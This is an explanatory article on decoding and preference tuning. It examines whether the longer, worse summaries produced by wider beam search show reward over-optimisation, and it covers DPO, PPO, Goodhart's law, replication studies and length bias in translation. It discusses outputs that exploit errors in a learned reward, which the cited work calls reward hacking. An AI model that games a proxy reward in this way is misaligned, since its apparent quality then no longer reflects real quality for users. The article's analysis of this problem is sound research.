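# Output length growth as a symptom of reward over-optimisation in language model decoding

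## Decoding, reward models and over-optimisation

A large language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, and a separate procedure, the decoder, uses them to choose the output. Some decoders search by comparing many possible outputs and returning the one with the highest score. When developers have tuned a model on human preferences, widening this search can make its outputs much longer and worse. Some researchers interpret the extra length as a symptom of reward over-optimisation, in which further optimising an imperfect learned measure of quality stops improving real quality or reduces it. Whether they are right depends on how decoders score text and how preference tuning changes the probabilities.

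### From next-token probabilities to a whole output

The pieces are tokens, mostly words and fragments of words, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole output y is the product of these probabilities along the way:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

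Software works with logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum. A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. Surprisal is never negative, so adding a token never raises an output's log-probability.

The vocabulary includes a non-text end token, and decoding stops when the decoder chooses it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) defines the length of an output as the first position at which this token appears. The model has no separate setting for length. The end token has some probability at every position, and the length depends on those probabilities and the decoder's rule for choosing tokens. Developers usually also cap the number of tokens, which cuts off an output that would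 otherwise continue.

Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.45 comes up 45% of the time. In practice, developers adjust the probabilities before the draw, for instance by removing very unlikely tokens.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which can lead to a poor choice of tokens later. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial outputs at once. The number it keeps, k, is called the beam width, and a width of 1 is greedy decoding. At every step, beam search extends each partial output with every token in the vocabulary, ranks the results by total log-probability, and keeps the best k. A candidate is finished when it reaches the end token. Once enough candidates have finished, the decoder returns the one with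 the highest score.

A made-up tree shows the difference. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.5, "A" with 0.4 or "My" with 0.1. The next token after "The" is "dog" (0.4), "cat" (0.35) or "bird" (0.25). The next token after "A" is "dog" (0.9) or "cat" (0.1). After either "The dog" or "A dog", the end token has probability 0.8 and "barked" has 0.2.

| Step | Width 1 keeps | Width 2 keeps |
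|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The" (0.50) | "The" (0.50) and "A" (0.40) |
| 2 | "The dog" (0.20) | "A dog" (0.36) and "The dog" (0.20) |
| 3 | "The dog" + end token (0.16) | "A dog" + end token (0.288) and "The dog" + end token (0.16) |

With width 1, the decoder keeps only "The" at the first step. With width 2, it also keeps "A" for one more step, so it can reach the very probable "dog" that follows. The result has probability 0.288 instead of 0.16, or a total surprisal of 1.24 nats instead of 1.83. Here the wider search happens to find the most probable output in the whole tree. Beam search does not guarantee this in a real tree, which has tens of thousands of branches at every node, though a wider beam usually gets closer.

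Many implementations use length normalisation instead of ranking candidates by the plain sum. They divide each output's log-probability by its length, or by a power of its length, before comparing candidates. This changes which output lengths can rank highest, so readers need to know the scoring rule to interpret any report of long or short outputs from a beam search.

Aboulalaâ notes that a highly probable output is typical but not necessarily correct, and that the single most probable text is often bland or repetitive. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a beam width between 2 and 5 is usually enough, and sampling is now more common for open-ended text. Aboulalaâ describes beam search as largely abandoned in conversational systems as of 2026, but recommends it for tasks such as translation and speech recognition, where the input largely fixes the output.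 Beam search remains useful for studying over-optimisation because the model stays fixed while a single number, the beam width, sets how hard the decoder searches.

### Turning preferences into a reward

Training on large amounts of text teaches a model to continue text, not to give good answers. Developers therefore usually fine-tune it first on examples of good answers and then on comparisons, because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The second answer, which was more up to date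 and many times longer, won the comparison, but the label doesn't record why.

A reward model turns such comparisons into a score. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced, so that it outputs one number r(x, y) for a prompt and an answer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂:

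P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences in score matter, because adding 10 to every answer's score would fit the data equally well.

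The next stage uses the scores to change the language model. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable. With nothing to hold it back, this process can carry the model towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

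maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, the version from before preference tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], summed over all outputs y

The KL divergence is zero when the tuned model and the reference model are identical. Otherwise it is positive and measures, in nats, how much more probable the tuned model's outputs are on average under the tuned model than under the reference. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat, so a lower β lets the tuned model move further from the reference to increase reward.

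Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter route, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best possible model is thus the reference model with every output reweighted by its reward, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β gives the reward more influence. If the reference model makes two outputs equally probable and one has a reward higher by 1, the tuned model makes that output about 7 times as probable as the other when β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as probable when β = 0.1.

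Solving the same equation for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains contains nothing but the probabilities of the two language models, and developers can train π on the comparisons directly. For each pair, with y₁ the preferred answer, DPO minimises

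−log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

The quantity β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] is the implicit reward. Anyone with both models can compute it for any output, just as they could query a separate reward model. It is learned from the same kind of finite, noisy comparisons, so skipping the separate model does not remove the risk that the reward is wrong.

The implicit reward is what connects preference tuning to beam search. Rearranging its definition gives

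β log π(y | x) = implicit reward + β log π₀(y | x)

so a decoder that looks for outputs with high probability under a DPO-trained model is also, in part, looking for outputs with high learned reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work this out token by token. They show that, for the optimal model, searching for likelihood is equivalent to searching for reward under the KL-penalised objective. On this view, a wider beam means harder optimisation against the learned reward. The second term deserves attention too, though. A search can raise the total by finding text with a higher reward, or by finding text that was already very probable under the reference model, and the total alone does not tell which of these happened.

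### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

The proxy reward is the learned, imperfect score that training or search maximises. It may come from a separate reward model or be the implicit reward of a DPO-trained language model. The gold reward represents true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes it as a quantity that encodes human preferences and is never observed. Experiments therefore use human raters, a larger reward model, or another language model acting as a judge as a substitute. A judge typically compares each output with a fixed alternative, and the win rate is the share of these comparisons that the outputs win. All of these substitutes make errors, possibly including errors about length.

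Best-of-n sampling is a third common way to optimise a proxy, besides training and beam search. It draws n outputs from the model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This changes the distribution of outputs that users receive without changing the model's parameters. The KL divergence between the new and original distributions is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. This bound is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Aouad and colleagues treat KL divergence as a budget that limits how much a developer optimises against the proxy.

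All these methods are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward is still rising but the gold reward has stopped rising or begun to fall.

Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the typical relationship between optimisation and reward. With no optimisation, the outputs are those of the reference model. A little optimisation raises both the proxy and gold rewards, because most outputs that score somewhat higher are somewhat better. As optimisation increases, more of the highest-scoring outputs' advantage comes from errors in the proxy. The gold reward flattens, peaks and declines while the proxy reward keeps rising, so the proxy reward alone gives no sign of the decline.

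An imperfect proxy does not have to behave like this. Wahi gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. It ranks outputs correctly, so best-of-n does no harm however large n becomes. The effect of a proxy's errors depends on which outputs they favour. Only heavy optimisation exposes errors far from the reference model's usual outputs, but a small amount of selection exposes those close by. Wahi also reports work on inference-time methods in which the gold reward improves throughout, declines from the start, or dips and then recovers, depending on the conditions. A fall in quality under a wider beam therefore shows over-optimisation only if the proxy reward was rising at the time.

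A bias towards length is an obvious candidate for an exploitable scoring error. Wahi points out that if a scorer rewards long answers without properly checking whether they are correct, training can make the model more verbose and selection can favour verbose candidates.

### What a longer, worse output might mean

Rafailov and colleagues tested their account of likelihood search by running beam search on DPO-trained summarisers. Beyond a certain beam width, the summaries became much longer and lost quality. They took this as a sign of reward over-optimisation, though other interpretations are possible.

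Longer outputs may be a symptom of over-optimisation. On this explanation, the search has reached outputs that the learned reward overrates, and verbosity is their most visible flaw. An output cut back to normal length would then still be poor. Alternatively, length may be the cause of the trouble. The learned reward favours extra words in themselves, so the search selects padded summaries, and the padding makes them worse. Comparing outputs of equal length should then remove most of the loss in quality. A third possibility is that the length comes from the decoder's scoring or stopping rule and has little to do with preferences. The reference model, which has had no preference tuning, should then also produce longer outputs when the same decoder searches it with a wider beam.

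These explanations can also be true together, since a decoder that favours long outputs would more easily reach outputs where the reward for length is wrong. A plot of average length against beam width is consistent with all of them.

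## The beam-search experiment on preference-tuned summarisers

If Rafailov and colleagues are right about likelihood search, widening the beam should improve summaries until the search starts to exploit errors in the learned reward. In their experiment, summaries improved and then got worse as the beam widened. The decline is evidence about the reward only to the extent that searching for probable text matches searching for high reward.

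### Why searching for likelihood also searches for reward

The formula β log π = implicit reward + β log π₀ applies to finished outputs. Beam search also ranks unfinished ones, so Rafailov and colleagues derive a token-level version.

Let sₜ be the prompt plus all the tokens before position t, and let r(sₜ, yₜ) be the reward for adding token yₜ. Let V(sₜ) be the value of the partial output, which is roughly the best total the model could still collect by continuing from there. The value is zero once the output has ended. Adding a particular token is then worth

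Q(sₜ, yₜ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + β log π₀(yₜ | sₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second comes from the KL penalty and lowers the total for tokens with low probability under the reference model. The third is the value of everything that can follow.

The optimal model under the KL-penalised objective gives each token a probability proportional to exp(Q/β). These probabilities sum to one if V(sₜ) equals β log Σ exp(Q(sₜ, y)/β), where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives

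β log π(yₜ | sₜ) = Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ)

Substituting the expression for Q gives

β log π(yₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + β log π₀(yₜ | sₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Now add up this equation for the first m tokens. The value after each token appears once with a plus sign and once, in the next token's equation, with a minus sign. All the values cancel except the last and the first:

β log π(y₁ … yₘ | x) = total reward so far + β log π₀(y₁ … yₘ | x) + V(sₘ₊₁) − V(s₁)

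V(s₁) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every candidate and does not affect their order. (The paper prints this constant with the opposite sign, but the ranking is the same either way.) Ranking partial outputs by likelihood is therefore equivalent to ranking them by the sum of the reward so far, β times the reference log-probability, and the value of what can follow. An optimal DPO model's token probabilities already include that last term, whereas developers who search with a separate reward model usually have to train another model to estimate it. When an output is finished, the value of what can follow is zero, so the ranking depends only on reward plus β times the reference log-probability.

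The reference term can outweigh the reward. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, point out that even a perfectly trained model with an error-free reward can make a worse output more probable than a better one. Suppose β is 0.1 and the better output's reward is higher by 0.5. Preference tuning then multiplies its probability, relative to the worse output's, by e⁵, or about 148. If the reference model made the worse output 1,000 times as probable, the worse output is still more probable after tuning.

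The equivalence is also weaker than it may sound, because every language model satisfies it for some reward. A model with no preference tuning fits the formula with a reward of zero, and the search then selects only for high probability under the reference model.

Beam search also only approximates the full search, since it permanently discards candidates at every step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a worst-case example for a closely related search guided by an exact value function for the KL-penalised objective. In that example, the beam width must grow exponentially with the output length, or the search drops the right first token and never recovers it. Ordinary summaries may be easier to search, but five or twenty beams cover a tiny part of the tree.

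### Better with five beams, worse with more

Rafailov and colleagues started from Pythia 2.8B, an openly released language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used the TL;DR dataset, which contains 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, collected by OpenAI. They first fine-tuned the model on example summaries and then trained it with DPO for one pass through the comparisons. They trained three models this way, each with a different value of β, which controls how far a model can stray from the reference model.

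For each beam width, the models summarised 256 held-out posts from the dataset. GPT-4 compared every summary with the one people had preferred for the same post. The researchers asked it which summary better covered the most important points, without mentioning brevity. They randomised the order of the two summaries because language models used as judges can favour whichever comes first.

With five beams, win rates were 10 to 15% higher than with one. The researchers note that this improvement is comparable to published gains from search guided by a separately trained value function, and using five beams takes a one-line code change. With more than five beams, the average summary length grew very rapidly and win rates fell.

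A win rate near 50% measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so chance could easily produce differences of a few points between neighbouring widths. Chance is unlikely to produce a gain of 10 to 15 percentage points. But if the figure is a relative increase, a win rate of 50% would rise by only 5 to 7.5 points, and the evidence for the gain would be much weaker.

Some of the improvement at five beams may also come from reduced randomness rather than a better search. The researchers generated text at a temperature of 1.0 and restricted each choice to the 50 most probable tokens, which are settings for random sampling. The baseline used a beam width of 1, which normally means greedy decoding but here may have meant a random draw.

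The decline beyond five beams is harder to attribute to the judge. Rafailov and colleagues note that GPT-4 has a well-known bias towards longer answers, which should have raised the scores of the long summaries. The summaries' win rates fell anyway, so a judge without this bias would probably have recorded a larger fall.

### A similar pattern after PPO

In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues repeated the test on a summariser that the company CarperAI had tuned with PPO. The summariser was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the same Reddit dataset. The researchers used the same sampling settings, number of prompts and judge, and reported results for 1, 2, 5 and 7 beams. Their graphics card ran out of memory when they tried wider beams.

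Two beams produced shorter summaries with a higher win rate. With more than two beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate declined. The benefit of beam search was smaller than for the DPO models and ended earlier.

The result makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of the DPO training formula. PPO optimises the same KL-penalised objective using a separate reward model, so the tuned model's probabilities should also approximately reflect a learned reward. As in the DPO experiment, beam search used the tuned language model's probabilities, not the reward model.

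The summaries got shorter at two beams, so the judge's bias towards long answers cannot explain why it preferred them. Length fell at first and then rose as the beam widened, so a wider beam does not always produce longer summaries.

### What happened in individual summaries

The averages hide large differences between posts. Rafailov and colleagues print summaries of three posts from the model with β = 0.1. Their approximate lengths in words are:

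| Subject of the post | 1 beam | 5 beams | 20 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-taught illustrator considers college | 32 | 43 | 51 |
| A shop worker pricks her hand on a used syringe | 39 | 55 | 200 |
| A security guard helps a man in a wheelchair | 33 | 48 | 48 |

The average length of these three summaries rises from 49 words at 5 beams to 100 at 20 beams. One summary accounts for nearly all of the increase. Of the other two, the illustrator's gains eight words and the guard's changes only by one comma.

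The syringe summary at 20 beams begins with 62 words that closely follow the five-beam version. It then starts a new passage with "A:", as if answering a question, and copies the post from its first line. The copy breaks off mid-sentence. Without the copied passage, the summary would be about as good as the one from five beams.

Copying is already visible at five beams, where win rates were still high. The five-beam summaries of the syringe and wheelchair posts both end with a sentence taken word for word from the post. The copying may even have improved accuracy. In the single-beam summary of the wheelchair post, wearing headphones leads the guard to help the man, whereas in the post the guard noticed him only because the headphones were off that day. The five-beam summary gets this right, largely by reusing the guard's own words.

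The researchers capped length at 512 tokens, and the syringe summary probably hit that limit. Its 200 words would come to well under 512 tokens, so the cap presumably covered the post and the summary together. Any summary that reached the cap would have been longer without it, so the reported average lengths for wide beams are too low. A long post also leaves less room for runaway text than a short one.

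Three examples are too few to show how often copying happened across the 256 posts, but they do show that average length can rise steeply while most summaries stay about the same length. A plot of the median length, or of the share of summaries that hit the cap, would have shown whether a few very long outputs caused the rise or summaries became longer in general.

### From longer summaries to over-optimisation

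Rafailov and colleagues write that the exploding length is a sign of reward over-optimisation, which "would explain the degradation in performance". Their argument has five premises:

1. Searching for likelihood under a DPO model means searching for its learned reward plus β times the reference log-probability.
2. A wider beam pushes this search further and so reaches outputs with a higher learned reward.
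3. Beyond five beams, the judge prefers the model's summaries less often.
4. Beyond five beams, the summaries become much longer.
5. In other studies, rapid growth in length accompanies over-optimisation of a learned reward.

They conclude that wide beams exploit errors in the learned reward, and that this is why the summaries get worse.

The experiment directly tests only the claims about win rate and length. The link between likelihood and reward is mathematical, and the researchers take the connection between length and over-optimisation from earlier work, including the scaling-law study by Gao and colleagues.

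The weakest premise is that wider beams reach a higher learned reward. The experiment uses the judge's win rate as a stand-in for the gold reward but does not report the learned (proxy) reward, so any rise in the total score could have come from the reference term instead. Copied text could plausibly raise that term, because a model that has begun to repeat a passage usually assigns high probability to the rest of it, with or without preference tuning.

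The researchers had both the tuned and reference models, so with little extra work they could have calculated the implicit reward of every selected summary and plotted the average against beam width. If the average rose beyond five beams while the win rate fell, that would be over-optimisation by definition. If it stayed flat or fell, the learned reward would be an unlikely cause. Running the same beam widths on the reference model would have shown whether the long summaries also appear without preference tuning.

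Rafailov and colleagues word their claims fairly cautiously, describing the results as "consistent with" their account of beam search and elsewhere calling reward hacking "potentially an issue with deeper search". The results fit that account, but they would look much the same if wide beams simply made the summariser more likely to continue past a natural ending.

The experiment is also narrow. It covers one task, in which the prompt contains a whole post that the model can copy, and two models, with 2.8 and 6 billion parameters. A single judge model made all the comparisons. The direction of its length bias is known, but nobody knows how that bias applies to a summary that suddenly turns into a copy of the post.

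### Tests on other models

No published study appears to have replicated the full experiment on newer models, plotting both length and win rate against beam width. Several studies have tested parts of it, and most find much smaller effects on quality.

The closest experiment comes from Berdoz and colleagues, who trained Llama models with 3 billion parameters using DPO on three preference datasets. They treated scores from separate reward models as the measure of true quality. Widening an ordinary beam search changed these scores only slightly, with no clear gain. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024), Wu, Fernandes and colleagues compared greedy decoding with ten-beam search on five Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Using ten beams lowered the average win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, by 0.5 percentage points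 after a correction for length. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores conversations from 1 to 10, the average score fell by 0.09. Choosing the longest of 30 sampled answers lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.5 points.

The tiny loss at ten beams, twice the width at which the DPO summarisers did best, suggests that searching preference-tuned models does not always cause a severe decline. One possible reason is that tuned chat models give the decoder fewer likely tokens to choose from. In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that the chat version of Llama-2 7B concentrated its probability on far fewer tokens than the untuned version, and that its results on most tasks depended less on the decoding method. Beam search slightly raised the chat model's win rate on an earlier version of AlpacaEval, from 76.4% to 77.9%.

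*Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs* (2024) provides some support for the early peak in conversational models. Two beams gave better results than greedy decoding, and additional beams reduced the gain, much as in the PPO experiment.

The summarisation results from Shi and colleagues fit poorly with the over-optimisation account. They tested beam widths of 4 and 8 on news articles and kept the better setting for each dataset. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person.

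| Model and dataset | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama-2 7B, XSum | 27.2 | 21.9 |
| Untuned Llama-2 7B, CNN/DailyMail | 23.4 | 20.7 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat, XSum | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat, CNN/DailyMail | 22.6 | 23.7 |

Beam search made the untuned model's summaries worse and the chat model's slightly better. The untuned model has had no preference tuning, so a learned preference reward cannot have caused its decline. ROUGE-L is a crude measure of quality, and these scores do not show whether the summaries grew longer. Still, the results show why the missing test on the reference model matters.

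Studies of reasoning tasks, where preferences are not the issue, also find that searching for likely outputs can do harm. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) covers beam widths of up to 4 on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the search ranked candidates by perplexity, a measure based on average surprisal, no width improved accuracy and two models got worse. When a separate model graded each reasoning step, all three did best at the widest setting. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) gives a similar explanation for models trained only on worked examples: some poor steps receive inflated scores, and beam search amplifies these errors by selecting those steps. This resembles over-optimisation, but the faulty score is the model's own probability.

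The strongest support for an exploitable preference reward comes from a different search by Berdoz and colleagues. They removed the reference term and maximised the implicit reward alone, log (π/π₀), among tokens that were plausible under the DPO model. Choosing the best token one step at a time worked very well. On one dataset, Skywork, it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average quality score from 8.5 under greedy decoding to 13.7. But in a further test on Skywork with a stricter filter for plausible tokens, scores fell rapidly as the beam widened, which the researchers describe as "reminiscent of inference-time over-optimization".

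The researchers trace much of the damage to places where the next token is obvious. Both models give that token a high probability, so its implicit reward is close to zero and a less likely token can score higher. When the researchers stopped using the implicit reward at such places, wider beams began to help. With their ordinary beam search, which includes the reference term, results had barely changed as the beam widened. The difference suggests that the reference term normally protects likelihood search from the worst errors in the implicit reward. It also weakens the assumption that the Pythia models' long summaries had the highest reward.

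## Why likelihood search normally shortens outputs

Before preference tuning became common, translation researchers knew that wide beams could ruin a model's outputs. The translations became too short, and some were empty. A wider search therefore does not by default produce the rapid lengthening that Rafailov and colleagues saw in their summarisers.

### The cost of every extra token

Plain beam search ranks outputs by total log-probability, and every token lowers that total. An empty output contains only the end token, which is very improbable at the first position and so lowers the total by a large amount. A full translation lowers it a little at each token. If the translation is long enough, these small reductions add up to more than the single large one, and the empty output scores higher.

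Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, measured both quantities for a German–English translation model. The tokens of the human translations had an average surprisal of 0.40 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67. Ending immediately had a surprisal of 8.94 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 7,600. They also tested the model with label smoothing, a common training technique that curbs overconfidence by moving a little of the target probability to wrong tokens. These averages give the following total surprisals, where the lower total wins:

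| Length of the full translation | Full | Empty | Full, with label smoothing | Empty, with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 4.0 | 8.94 | 5.1 | 9.41 |
| 20 tokens | 8.0 | 8.94 | 10.2 | 9.41 |
| 30 tokens | 12.0 | 8.94 | 15.3 | 9.41 |

The empty output becomes more probable than the full translation once that translation reaches 23 tokens, or 19 with label smoothing. Random sampling from the model would still produce an empty translation only about once in 7,600 draws. Nearly all the probability belongs to full translations, but it is spread over so many that each has very little.

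The table treats the probability of an empty output as fixed. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found that it falls as the source sentence gets longer, but only moderately. The probability of any particular full translation falls faster, roughly exponentially, so an empty output is most likely to outscore every full translation when the source sentence is long.

### How a wider beam finds the short output

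A narrow beam usually discards the empty output before the longer candidates' probabilities fall below its own. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) show this with a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing. The end token ranks 622nd at the first step, so a beam of 10 or even 100 drops it. The empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1, and the correct translation falls below that by the third step. A beam wide enough to keep the empty translation would therefore rank it above the correct one.

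Likelihood search also favours outputs that stop partway. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, found that wider beams reach the end token earlier, which adds more short candidates to the finished set. These tend to score higher than longer candidates.

Murray and Chiang attribute this shortening to label bias, a weakness of models that assign probabilities one token at a time. After any partial output, the probabilities of all possible continuations must sum to one, so if the model has overestimated a partial output, no later token can correct the mistake. In their toy example, a model translating the French "un hélicoptère" word by word gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. After "a", it divides the probability among "helicopter" (0.6), "chopper" (0.3) and "whirlybird" (0.1), but after "an" the only option is "autogyro". The most probable translation is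 therefore "an autogyro" at 0.4, ahead of "a helicopter" at 0.36. Greedy decoding gets the right answer because it drops "an" at the first step. The end token is an extreme case because nothing follows it, so the probability of an output that stops too early is never divided among continuations.

The extent of this shortening was unclear until Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, replaced beam search with an exact search. Their algorithm follows one branch at a time and abandons a partial output once its log-probability falls below that of the best finished output so far. This never discards the most likely output, because further tokens can only lower the log-probability. They ran it on the 2,169 sentences of the WMT15 English–German test set, a standard translation benchmark. BLEU, the quality measure in the results below, scores a translation's overlap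 with a human one from 0 to 100. The length ratio is the length of the outputs divided by that of the human translations.

| Search | BLEU | Length ratio | Empty outputs | Most probable output missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 0% | 73.6% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 0% | 57.7% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 51.8% | 0% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, it was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. When they ruled out empty outputs by requiring translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were only slightly longer than that minimum. Ordinary beam search produced good translations largely because it failed to find the most probable ones.

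Likelihood search favours short outputs partly because of how developers train models. Shi, Xiao and Knight point out that models use the same end token for sentences of every length, so the token gets some probability even at positions where no training sentence ends. They gave each length its own end token, which cut the share of empty German–English translations from 52.5% to 2.5% at a beam width of 512. The length ratio rose from 0.26 to 0.74, but the translations were still too short.

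Even a perfectly trained model's most probable output could be bad. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and training data in which a small share of the examples come from a set of ten bad ones. If that share is above about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, each bad abstract is more probable than any individual good one.

### Correcting the score for length

Developers usually deal with the brevity bias by changing the score. Let |y| be the number of tokens in an output, including the end token. Length normalisation ranks outputs by

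log P(y | x) / |y|^α

With α = 0 this is the plain log-probability, and with α = 1 it is the average per token. In the German–English example with α = 1, the full translation has an average surprisal of 0.40 whatever its length, far better than the empty output's 8.94. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, has listed a default exponent of 1.0. It calls the exponent the length penalty, which is misleading because a positive value favours longer outputs. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) uses a gentler divisor, (5 + |y|)^α / (5 + 1)^α.

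The per-word reward adds a fixed bonus γ for each token:

log P(y | x) + γ|y|

In the example without label smoothing, a per-token bonus γ of about 0.11 is enough for a 30-token translation to score higher than the empty one. Too large a bonus makes outputs too long, because every token with a surprisal below γ raises the score, including tokens in a phrase the model has begun to repeat.

Huang, Zhao and Ma (2017), in *When to Finish?*, avoid this with a bounded length reward, which stops growing at an expected length L:

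log P(y | x) + γ × min(|y|, L)

They set L to the length of the source sentence times the average length ratio of human translations to their sources, which was 1.27 for Chinese–English. Without a reward, the best beam width was 4, with a BLEU score of 32.2 and a length ratio of 0.88. With γ = 1.2, the best width rose to 15, the BLEU score to 34.7 and the length ratio to 0.97. Yang and colleagues refined the method by predicting L separately for each sentence.

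The bound also provides a safe stopping rule. Under plain log-probability, the search can end once a finished output scores higher than every partial one, because extending a partial output can only lower its score. With an unbounded reward or length normalisation, a longer continuation might still overtake the finished output. The bounded reward limits the bonus a partial output can still gain, so the search can end once no partial output could overtake the finished one even with the largest remaining bonus.

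Murray and Chiang used these corrections to test whether brevity explains the harm from wide beams. They tuned γ on a small set of translations until the outputs were about the right length. Their Russian–English results, with length ratios in brackets, were:

| Score | BLEU at width 10 | BLEU at width 100 | BLEU at width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-probability | 24.9 (0.90) | 23.3 (0.84) | 3.7 (0.31) |
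| Tuned per-word reward | 26.5 (0.98) | 26.5 (0.98) | 25.7 (1.02) |
| Length normalisation | 26.2 (0.96) | 26.3 (0.96) | 25.3 (1.02) |

Without a correction, 37.3% of the translations at beam width 1,000 were empty. BLEU penalises short translations, which makes the drop look steeper, but a second measure, METEOR, also fell from 30.9 to 12.8. The reward removed nearly all of the decline. Murray and Chiang also tested sentences of ten words or fewer, where there is little room to cut, and found that widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered BLEU by less than 2 points even without a correction.

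The reward needs careful tuning, because the best value differed between language pairs, amounts of training data and beam widths. It also lowered BLEU slightly at most beam widths on English–French, where translations at width 10 were already slightly too long.

Stahlberg and Byrne's results with exact search support the same explanation. They could run the slower, length-constrained version on roughly half of their test set. On that half, plain exact search scored 27.2 BLEU, against 37.0 for beam search with a beam of 10. When they fixed the output at the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, so the most probable translations of the right length were good. Length normalisation recovered most of the loss, with a score of 36.4, slightly below beam search.

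### From translation to open-ended text

In translation, the source sentence indicates how much text is needed. Summaries and stories leave the model more freedom, and the brevity bias could be weaker there. Riley and Chiang (2022) tested this in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* by varying only the amount of freedom.

They used German–English and Chinese–English translations of TED talks, with more than 200,000 training pairs for each language. They kept the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of each source sentence, but left the English translations whole. At 100% the task is ordinary translation. At 10% the model gets only the first few words and has to produce a plausible full sentence, and at 0% it gets no source text. They trained separate models for each setting, with the same architecture and three random starts. They decoded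 without length normalisation, up to a limit of 300 tokens, and compared the length ratios at different beam widths.

With full source sentences, outputs were slightly too short, and wider beams shortened them a little more. As Riley and Chiang removed source text, this bias grew, although they had expected it to fade, and beam width affected length more. With little source text, greedy outputs were much too long and wide-beam outputs were much too short.

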